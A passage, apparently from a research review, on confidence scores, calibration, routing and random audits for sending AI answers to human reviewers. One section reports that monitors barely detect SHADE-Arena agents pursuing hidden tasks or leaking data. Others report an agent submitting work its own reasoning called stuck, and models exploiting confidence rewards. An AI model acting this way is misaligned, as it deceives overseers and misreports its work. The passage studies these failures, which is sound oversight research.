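$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. In this form, temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so it cannot fully correct a model whose answers score 95% but are right 40% of the time. Platt scaling can, because it applies both a fitted slope $a$ and a fitted shift $b$ to the raw score $s$, giving $p' = \sigma(as+b)$. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps that best match the labelled answers. It can follow any rising pattern but needs more data to do so reliably.

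With Kotte's 22,500 labelled queries from a photo-management system, isotonic regression reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.12 to 0.03, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.08. On Xu and colleagues' 191 questions, Platt scaling raised the ECE of the best signal from 0.063 to 0.078.

With all three methods, an answer with a higher raw score never gets a lower rescaled score, provided that Platt's slope is positive. The table shows the effect on 100 hypothetical answers, 70 of which are correct.

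| Raw score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |

With one bin for each score, rescaling cuts the ECE from 0.24 to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.76. If reviewers have time for 30 answers, they get the same 30 with or without rescaling, and those include 17 of the 30 errors.

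Rescaling helps an operator choose a threshold. Suppose the operator wants reviewers to check every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. A threshold of 0.80 on the raw scores sends reviewers nothing, while the same threshold on the rescaled scores sends them 60 answers, including 26 of the errors. But a threshold of 0.97 on the raw scores would have sent them the same 60 answers.

Rescaling also made little difference to AUROC on real data. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the best signal had an AUROC of 0.804 before rescaling and after either temperature or Platt scaling. Isotonic regression gave 0.809, a small change that can arise because its flat steps give some wrongly ordered pairs the same score.

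This casts doubt on one of Kotte's conclusions. Kotte's system passes difficult queries from a small model to a larger one, and Kotte attributes its savings to calibration rather than to the choice of threshold. At equal accuracy, the system used the equivalent of 2.08 small-model runs per query, compared with 2.18 for a rival method that set its threshold on the uncalibrated token margins. But isotonic regression cannot reorder the queries, so a better-placed threshold on the same margins would have matched the lower figure.

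A rescaled score can also look better calibrated than it is. Suppose answers scored 0.80 are correct 95% of the time on factual questions and 65% of the time on reasoning puzzles. In an equal mix of the two, accuracy averages 80% and the score looks perfectly calibrated, but it overstates accuracy for anyone who handles only puzzles. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in the models they reached through providers' interfaces. Rescaling reduced ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09 when they pooled all the datasets, but ECE within single datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

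Fitting a separate curve for each type of question would address this. It could also change how answers of different types rank against each other, and so catch errors that a single curve would miss, but it requires labelled answers for every type.

### Deception questions

The signals performed far worse when Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The model was right on 76.8% of the 306 transcripts. The best of 19 confidence scores and 20 rescaled versions had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

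The result is less certain for most of the scores because they require repeated answers, which only 30 of the 306 transcripts had. An AUROC estimated from 30 cases can easily be off by 0.2. The overall confidence score was available for all 306 transcripts and had an AUROC of 0.509.

The labels may also be part of the problem. Xu and colleagues counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive only if the agent succeeded in its hidden task. An agent that tried and failed could therefore count as innocent, and a model that confidently flagged the attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found such a transcript, in which the agent leaked data, as the model had said, although the label implied otherwise.

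Their trained error predictor also did better than self-consistency on transcripts from two of the same three sources, with an average AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.62 for Qwen 3.5 9B. That model's answers, at least, contained detectable signs of error, but the predictor had to be trained on labelled mistakes to detect them.

### Routing by length of reasoning

Reasoning models tend to write more when a question is hard for them. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) used the number of tokens a model produces as a confidence signal, sending the questions with the longest outputs to a human expert. To send 10% of questions, the operator sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of output length, which requires no labelled answers.

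Three reasoning models answered 500 questions with numerical answers, all from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen3 235B got 2.8% of them wrong, and routing 7.5% of the questions cut its error rate on the rest to below 1%. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 5.8% to about 4% with 7.5% routed and to 3% with 20% routed. OpenAI's o3 started at 3.8% and did not improve with routing.

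Qwen3 made 14 errors, and about ten of them were among the 38 questions with the longest output. A random choice of 38 questions would have caught about one. Ranking by output length therefore worked very well here, though 14 errors is a small sample.

Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's proprietary tuning of o3's reasoning weakened the link between the length of its output and the difficulty of the question. o3 wrote an average of 2,200 tokens per question, compared with 10,800 for Qwen3. If they are right, a provider could make this signal unreliable by updating a model, and operators would have no warning.

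Zellinger and Thomson assumed an expert who answers every question instantly and correctly; no human experts took part in the experiment. An expert who got 10% of the 38 routed questions wrong would add about four errors to the roughly four that remain, doubling the total. If the expert got more than about ten wrong, the system would do worse than Qwen3 alone. To limit such errors, Zellinger and Thomson recommend choosing experts by testing them only on the kind of question the model gets wrong.

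Reasoning models are also slow. Qwen3 took an average of 126 seconds per question. Llama 3.1 405B, which does not reason at length, took 12 seconds but got 30.6% of the questions wrong. In the full "Fail Fast, or Ask" system, Llama answers every question first and scores its answer using P(True). The system releases the answer if the score is high, passes the question to the reasoning model if the score is middling, and sends it straight to the expert if the score is very low. The table gives the accuracy on questions that did not go to the expert, averaged over routing rates from 0 to 20%.

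| Questions that skip the reasoning model | Accuracy with DeepSeek R1 | Time saved | Cost saved | Accuracy with Qwen3 | Time saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | – | – | 99% | – | – |
| 50% | 93% | 26% | 36% | 96% | 28% | 2% |
| 60% | 91% | 37% | 46% | 93% | 38% | 12% |
| 75% | 85% | 55% | 64% | 86% | 56% | 30% |

If half the questions skip Qwen3, the average time should fall from 126 seconds to 12 + 63 = 75 seconds, a saving of 40%. The actual saving was only 28%, because Llama answers the easy questions and those left for Qwen3 take longer than average. Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag.

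The savings also depend on treating the expert's time as free. Qwen3 alone was right 97.2% of the time. The faster system, in which half the questions skip Qwen3, beats that only when the expert answers 15 to 20% of the questions. An operator who had to pay the expert might well prefer to wait for Qwen3 to answer every question.

### Training models to give honest confidence

To discourage confident guessing, Damani and colleagues had their model state a confidence $q$ with each answer during reasoning training and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the usual reward for a right answer. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

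$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states $q = p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This maximum rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

The logarithmic scoring rule also rewards honest probabilities, but it lacks this property. Under it, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score −0.19 on average. The model would therefore score higher by giving up on hard questions.

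On HotpotQA, the new reward left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1% against 63.0% for standard training. Stated confidence improved, with ECE falling from 0.37 to 0.03 and AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.69. On the six other datasets, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68. The ordinary model's answer probability ranked answers slightly better on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its AUROC was only 0.60 on the other datasets. Stated confidence trained with the new reward was therefore the best signal on unfamiliar questions, though this result comes only from a model with seven billion parameters.

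*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also scoring the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit poorly designed confidence rewards. These models were less accurate than models trained for accuracy alone, mainly on the harder questions.

Other methods reward a model more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a right answer a positive reward, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −1. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn −1, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Abstentions soon fell to almost zero under that scheme, while the three-way reward kept them at a meaningful level.

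Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, the model produced only wrong answers and abstentions on many questions, so abstaining always earned more reward on those questions. The model learned to abstain before it had learned to find right answers, and it did not recover.

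*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) started from Qwen3-8B, which rarely abstained even on questions it got wrong. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

If every abstention went to a person, reviewers would get more than half of the PopQA questions. With a numerical score, an operator with too few reviewers could adjust a threshold to send only the questions that most need a person, but a plain "I don't know" doesn't indicate which questions those are.

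### Whether agents know when to ask

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can ask a person for help before they finish. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they ask at the right moments. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated human, a language model that supplied the missing detail if the question was relevant and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

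Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and about 11% when it saw only the task description.

The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when it had to ask.

| Model | Database, all information | Database, must ask | Gaps asked about | Programming, all information | Programming, must ask | Gaps asked about |
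|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

Completion rates understate how well the agents ask questions, because an agent that misses one gap in four still fails the task. The share of gaps an agent asks about is the fairer measure, and no model asked about more than 37% of them in programming. All four models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

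The GPT models seldom detected missing information and proceeded on false assumptions. Gemini detected more of the gaps in the database tasks, but only 36% of its questions there were relevant. Claude often detected the gaps. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, its written reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted its work anyway. A review system that relied on Claude's questions would have missed these written warnings.

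Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks of one kind, it found more gaps, asked fewer pointless questions and completed more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other kind. Each test used only 30 new tasks. All of them contained gaps, so the experiment could not show whether the trained model would avoid asking questions when it had all the information it needed.

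## Confident errors that no reviewer sees

Selective review is weakest where overconfidence does the most harm, because the operator releases answers with high confidence scores unread, including the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend testing new ways of helping reviewers on confidently wrong answers, which may not reach people when answers are routed by confidence.

### How many errors escape review

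In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, the model was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, so it made about 236 errors. It was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences routed to reviewers, so about 111 of the errors went to them. The other 125 or so were among the 1,638 accepted sentences. Even perfect reviewers would have left those in place, so the system's accuracy could not have exceeded about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues do not state this ceiling, which is calculated from their published figures.

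The score was useful in this study, since routed sentences were five times as likely to be wrong as accepted ones (39.5% against 7.6%). But there were nearly six times as many accepted sentences, so they contained more errors in total.

The same calculation works for two other systems. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes an orthopaedic-note classifier that sends doubtful cases for review. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tests a small model that passes doubtful cases to a larger one.

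| | Fact-checking | Orthopaedic notes | Evidence inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers routed | 14.6% | 27.7% | 20% |
| Errors routed | 111 | 861 | 64 |
| Errors accepted | 125 | 564 | 25 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 7.6% | 15.6% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy if every routed error were corrected | 93.5% | 88.7% | 97.9% |

In the evidence-inference test, the 427 answers with the highest scores contained no errors, so the second premise can be close to true. But the premise is about serious errors, and these counts don't distinguish trivial errors from dangerous ones.

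### How often current models are confidently wrong

The rate of confident errors varies widely between models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a piece of writing, which even the best usually cannot do. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right person for only 16.9% of the texts, but only 0.4% of its answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more. The second figure was 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 1.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, just over 3% for two Gemini 4 models and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

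A low rate of confident errors can also mean that the model rarely states high confidence. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of questions about satellite images, Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time it stated a confidence of 0.9 or more, but it did so in only 1.9% of its runs. An operator with a threshold of 0.9 would have sent nearly every answer to reviewers. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.9 in 45.4% of its runs and was right in 98.9% of those, so about 0.5% of its answers were confident errors. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.9 in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those, so about 13% of its answers were confident errors.

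Rates were higher for chatbots answering legal questions. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted wrong answers that the chatbot had given a confidence score of at least nine out of ten. These made up 6.7% of cases for ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI.

Some confidence scores are too uniform to be useful. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), the stated confidence of Apple's on-device language model averaged about 99%, with an AUROC of at most 0.53. Response length, which worked well for Qwen3 on competition mathematics, was at chance on factual questions (AUROC 0.51) and somewhat better on reasoning tasks (0.68). A classifier that used only the output visible to users did little better than chance at separating confident right answers from confident wrong ones (AUROC 0.55).

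### Why repeated sampling misses them

Self-consistency and semantic entropy both rely on a model's wrong answers varying from sample to sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that stay the same. They took a model's most probable answer to a question, sampled 15 more, and called the first answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing as it did.

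For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. The AUROC was 0.46 for self-consistent errors, slightly worse than chance. This follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, since answers that all agree get the best possible score.

A probe did better, at 0.79, though it also scored well below the 0.92 it reached on inconsistent errors. Consistent errors evidently leave some trace inside the model.

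Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore more likely to be ones that repeated sampling cannot detect.

The later stages of training may also contribute. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took confident errors from models that had been through these stages and resampled each one ten times. In 68.4% of cases, the model gave the same invented name or fact every time. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but only 0.51, close to chance, on the instruction-tuned ones.

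Drawing more samples does not help either. A model with a 90% chance of giving a particular wrong answer will show about 90% agreement on it whether the operator draws 20 samples or 2,000. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some of a model's runs to estimate how strongly it favoured each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent draws with those preferences. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers in the remaining runs. For GPT-4.1, it accounted for 81–93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and less on open mathematics problems.

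A model's repeated answers to a question can often agree even where its accuracy is poor. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 people who tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options, asking each question 50 times. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. For 28% of the questions, everyone who ran them got a confidently wrong result. In a smaller check on 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those. Some GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, which inflates these error rates.

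Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same, by content rather than letter, on only 56% of the questions. An operator who uses self-consistency on multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between samples, which would expose some of the false agreement without requiring more samples.

GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes a difference by switching it on and off in the same two Qwen3 models. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to a question, drawn at random, are the same. If $n$ of the samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this is

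$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With five wrong samples, four of them identical, $C$ is 12/20, or 0.6. Reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on the MATH-500 competition problems. But it also made the models right more often, and the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The errors that remain look more like right answers because the wrong samples agree with each other more often.

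In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high answer probability indicated a right answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on. An operator who turned reasoning on and kept the old routing rule would have released the worse answers.

Models can make confident errors even when they know the answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong, with high certainty, when the prompt was worded differently. They found such errors at rates of 9% to 43% in three small models from 2023 and 2024. Rewording the question might expose some errors that resampling the same prompt would miss.

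### Searching for errors and auditing at random

The problem is older than chatbots. Machine-learning researchers call confident errors "unknown unknowns" because nothing alerts the operator to them, including the model's score. In 2011, Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost described Beat the Machine, a system that paid people to find cases a classifier got wrong, and paid more if the classifier had been confident. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues later proposed grouping similar cases and focusing on groups where earlier checks had found confident errors. Searches like these can find errors faster than random checking, but they do not show how common the errors are.

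Random audits do. The operator draws accepted answers at random and has someone check them. If a share $e$ of the accepted answers is wrong, the chance that $n$ checks find no error is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $e$ gives roughly

$$e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an operator checks 100 answers and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. For the 427 error-free answers in the evidence-inference test, the upper limit is 0.7%.

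| Error rate among accepted answers | Checks for a 99% chance of finding an error | Clean checks needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 12 |
| 5% | 90 | 60 |
| 1% | 459 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 3,000 |

The figure of 17 comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes auditing research done by AI. Auditors could choose some targets based on signs of risk, but would still pick a portion at random to track trends.

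A small audit can thus reveal that a threshold is far too low, but showing that errors are very rare takes many reviews. Audits also catch few errors directly. Checking 5% of the accepted sentences in the DeepMind study would have taken 82 reviews and found about six of the 125 errors. The benefit comes when the operator acts on the results, for example by raising the threshold or using the verdicts as labels to correct the score.

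The rule assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they miss 30% of them, 300 checks that find no errors rule out only error rates above 1.4%, rather than above 1%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the auditors' reliability is unknown, one verdict per answer is generally not enough to determine the true error rate. The operator then needs several verdicts on the same answer or an expert's ruling, either of which costs more.

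### Asking a second model

An operator can also put each question to another model and send the answer to a reviewer if the two models disagree. Tan and colleagues report an encouraging result: Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

One method feeds one model's answers into a second model and trains a probe on the second model's activations. On self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on Qwen itself had an AUROC of 0.83. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.87, and combining the two raised this only to 0.88. The method may therefore suit operators who can't access the weights of the model they use, since they can run an open model as the checker.

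Other studies found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that they often chose the same wrong option, especially when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. Zhang and colleagues cite its main result as 60% agreement when both models are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

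These figures differ partly because they cover different cases. The 60% and 87% include only cases where the models are already wrong, and multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers. The 9.6% covers all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those where the other model was right. It also comes from older models, and the overlap appears to grow as models become more accurate.

An operator needs to know how often the second model is right when the first is wrong. I calculated this from Shi and colleagues' figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 3,163 test questions. Gemini was right on only about 24% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while panels of three people were right on about 37%. Gemini was also wrong on 10% of all questions where Sonnet was right, compared with 8% where the reverse held. Sending reviewers every disagreement would therefore give them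 many right answers to check while missing the errors that the models share.

### Reviewing by stakes

A third remedy does not use the score. The operator lists the kinds of answer where a mistake would do serious harm, such as drug doses or large payments, and sends every such answer to a person.

One reason for this follows from the cost rule in the section on when handing over is worthwhile. If a review costs 2 dollars and a wrong payment costs 5,000 dollars, a perfect reviewer is worth using whenever the chance of error is above 0.04%. To show by audit that high-scoring answers are safer than that, the operator would need to check about 7,500 of them and find no errors. Without that evidence, the operator has no good reason to exempt high-scoring payments from review.

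But reviewers have to be more accurate than the model on these high-scoring answers, which is difficult. In the DeepMind study, the model was right on about 92% of the accepted sentences. By the same kind of calculation, a majority vote of the unassisted human raters was right on about 82% of them. Replacing the model's verdicts with theirs would have added more errors than it removed. Mandatory review therefore needs specialists, or a rule that reviewers change an answer only on firm evidence.

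The operator must also be able to tell from the request that the stakes are high. A rule for payments would not have caught the invented PGGB fund, which entered the client record as a routine detail.

### Thresholds with a promised error rate

Conformal methods use a sample of labelled cases, called the calibration set, to attach a statistical guarantee to any score. The original versions produce a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In selective review the system has to release a single answer, so newer methods limit the false discovery rate, here the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

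Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *A Linear Expectation Constraint for Selective Prediction and Routing with False-Discovery Control*, offer a simple version. The operator chooses a limit $\alpha$ and sorts the calibration answers by confidence. At any threshold, let $k$ be the number of calibration answers accepted and $m$ the number of those that are wrong. The operator then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while satisfying

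$$m + 1 \le \alpha k$$

The 1 is added because the next answer might be wrong. With a limit of 10%, a threshold passes if ten calibration answers meet it with no errors, 20 with one error or 50 with four. If no threshold passes, the system accepts nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested this on eight open models with two sets of questions, splitting the data at random 500 times. The average error rate among accepted answers stayed within the limit throughout. With a limit of 10% on the trivia questions, Qwen2.5 3B's error rate averaged 9.87%. The rule released 60% of the model's right answers, compared with 52% under a stricter method that puts an upper confidence bound on the error rate, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv do. With a limit of 5%, the rule released 27% of Qwen2.5 3B's right answers and nearly all of Llama 3.1 70B's. No threshold passed for Vicuna 7B.

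The method also extends to two models, where the first passes questions to the second when its uncertainty is high. The operator has to set both thresholds together. When Wang and colleagues set each one separately at the same limit, the combined system's error rate was no longer under control.

Wang and colleagues state that the chance of an accepted answer being wrong is at most $\alpha$, provided new cases resemble the calibration set. Their proof has a gap, because it treats the threshold as fixed although the operator chooses it using the calibration data. Suppose the score is unrelated to whether an answer is right, 20% of answers are wrong and $\alpha$ is 10%. The ten top-scoring calibration answers will all be right about 11% of the time, and the rule will then set a threshold, but 20% of the answers it accepts will still be wrong. In the tests, the scores were informative and the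 main calibration sets held thousands of answers, which probably explains why the average error rates came out close to the limit. These results are good evidence that the method works in such conditions, but the proof does not guarantee that the error rate will stay within the limit.

Even a sound guarantee of this type holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, and an operator has only one. If the average is 9.87%, the error rate was probably above 10% in many of the 500 splits. The guarantee is also least reliable for the strictest limits. For example, a system can pass a 1% limit with 100 error-free calibration answers, but under the audit rule, those answers would show only that the error rate is below about 3%.

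The average also covers all types of question. Suppose a system accepts 900 routine answers, of which 5% are wrong, and 100 answers about drug doses, of which half are wrong. Its overall error rate is 9.5%, which is within a 10% limit. Protecting the patients would require a separate threshold for dose questions and enough labelled dose questions to set it.

The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, as with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method. In Sánchez's office-document test, adding irrelevant documents roughly doubled the error rate among Claude Fable 5's high-scoring answers, so a threshold set without those documents would have released about twice the expected share of errors.

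## Using reviewers' verdicts to correct the score

Each review also labels an answer as right or wrong. With enough of these labels, the operator can measure how often answers with a given score are right on a particular task. If reviewers check 200 answers scored 0.95 and find 140 of them right, a score of 0.95 means about 70% accuracy on this task, give or take six percentage points. The operator can replace the score with the measured accuracy, or fit a curve through all the score levels with a method such as isotonic regression. The labels come from reviews the operator already pays for, but they cover only the answers that reviewers see.

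### Accepting a score level too early

Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.25, so a perfect reviewer is worth using when the model's accuracy is below 75%. A system first sends reviewers ten answers at each score level. If fewer than 75% of the reviewed answers at a level were right, it keeps sending more until the share reaches 75%. It then accepts answers at that level without review.

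| True accuracy at this score | Correct decision | Chance that the system eventually accepts the level |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Route | 30% |
| 70% | Route | 72% |
| 90% | Accept | Nearly 100% |

If eight of the first ten answers at the 60% level happen to be right, the system accepts the level and reviews stop. The accuracy in the operator's records will stay at 80%, while 400 of the next 1,000 answers are wrong.

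An estimate that is too low by chance does little harm. If only six of the first ten answers at the 90% level are right, the system keeps sending answers at that level to reviewers, and the extra verdicts correct the estimate. Only overoptimistic estimates persist under selective labels, because the system gets no verdicts on answers it doesn't send to reviewers.

### Weighting audited answers

Random audits of accepted answers supply the missing verdicts, but the operator cannot simply add them to the verdicts on routed answers. Suppose a system sends 200 of 1,000 answers to reviewers, accepts the other 800, and audits a random 5% of those.

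| | Answers | Checked | Found wrong | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed | 200 | 200 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Accepted | 800 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

Reviewers found 82 errors in 240 checks, which suggests an error rate of 34%. The correct estimate is 120 errors in 1,000 answers, or 12%. To get it, the operator divides each error found by the probability $\pi_i$ that someone would check that answer:

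$$\text{estimated errors} = \sum_{i\ \text{checked}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. An error with a 5% chance of an audit counts as 20 when an auditor finds it and as 0 otherwise, so it counts as 1 on average. This weighting removes the bias as long as every answer has some chance of being checked, but it also makes the estimate noisy. Two errors in 40 audits are compatible with anything from about 5 to 135 errors among the 800 accepted answers.

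The operator has to record each probability when the system makes the choice, since it may be impossible to reconstruct later. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that does this. The system estimates how likely an image post is to be low quality, passes posts with low estimates and sends the rest to reviewers. For each verdict, it records whether the post came from routing or from an audit, and the probability of that audit. The team also caps very large weights, which reduces the noise but reintroduces some bias.

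Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the same weights to adjust the threshold continuously. The operator chooses the share $\alpha$ of all errors that may escape review. The system checks every answer below the threshold $t$ and a random share $\gamma$ of those above it. After each check, it updates the threshold:

$$t_{\text{new}} = t + \eta\,(1-\pi-\alpha)\,\frac{e}{\pi}$$

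The probability $\pi$ is 1 for a routed answer and $\gamma$ for an audited one, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Correct answers don't change the threshold. With $\alpha$ at 10%, $\gamma$ at 5% and $\eta$ at 0.01, an error among the routed answers lowers the threshold by 0.001, while an error found in an audit raises it by 0.17. The audit error has a large effect because it represents about 20 others that nobody checked.

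Gibbs and colleagues proved that the expected share of errors that escape review differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)/n$, where $n$ is the expected number of errors the model has made. With these settings, the gap is below three percentage points after 4,000 errors. The guarantee holds for any score, even if the model's accuracy changes over time, but the operator must review more answers if the score is poor. With a random score, letting only 10% of errors escape would require reviewing 90% of the answers.

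The researchers tested three versions of the method on chatbots' responses to unsafe requests. They counted a response as an error if human raters judged it unsafe. GPT-5.4 judged each response eight times, and the score was the share of those judgments that rated it safe. On 7,040 responses, the share of errors that escaped review stayed close to the target. On another 1,361, which included attacks designed to fool automatic judges, that share slightly exceeded the target for two of the three versions.

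### Learning from a queue of experts

Audits take reviewers' time, and verdicts arrive late when reviewers are busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats both problems together. In its model, each answer has a confidence level $j$, such as how many of 20 repeated answers agree. The system either accepts the answer or puts the question in a queue of limited length. Experts, who are always right, work through the queue. The system receives a verdict only when they finish a question, so it never receives one for an accepted answer.

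The system pays $E$ for each wrong answer it releases, $C$ for each review and a small charge per round for every question in the queue. If $h_j$ is the model's accuracy at confidence level $j$ and $b$ questions are already waiting, the best rule is to route the answer when

$$E\,(1-h_j) > C + W(b)$$

The left side is the expected cost of an error. $W(b)$ is the expected rise in future costs from adding one question to the queue. The researchers calculate it by working backwards from the last round. Without a queue, $W(b)$ is zero and this is Chow's rule.

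The accuracy cut-off for routing an answer depends heavily on the queue. In the main experiments, $E$ was 1, $C$ was 0.25, each waiting question added a penalty of 0.03 per round, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. Without the waiting penalty, the system should route answers with an accuracy below 75%. With it, the cut-off in the final round is 69% if the queue is empty, 61% if one question is waiting and 52% if two are. In earlier rounds, when a routed question can also delay later ones, the cut-off with an empty queue is at most 69%.

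The study's medical example shows what reviewers' verdicts add to the raw score. Two small Qwen3 models answered each multiple-choice question in MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, the self-consistency score was 100%, but the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The table assumes there is no queue.

| Model | Accuracy when unanimous | Expected error cost | Review cost | Best choice | Choice if the score is taken at face value |
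|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 79% | 0.21 | 0.25 | Accept | Accept |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 68% | 0.32 | 0.25 | Route | Accept |

Accepting the smaller model's unanimous answers because of their score costs 320 in errors per 1,000 answers, while reviewing them all would cost 250. A queue can reverse the decision to review them. With one question already waiting in the final round, the cut-off is 61%, so the system should accept the smaller model's unanimous answers too.

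### A deliberately pessimistic estimate

The system does not know $h_j$ at the start. The study's algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids accepting a level too early by using a low estimate of its accuracy. If $n$ verdicts at a level have an average accuracy of $\hat h$, the estimate is the smallest $q$ for which

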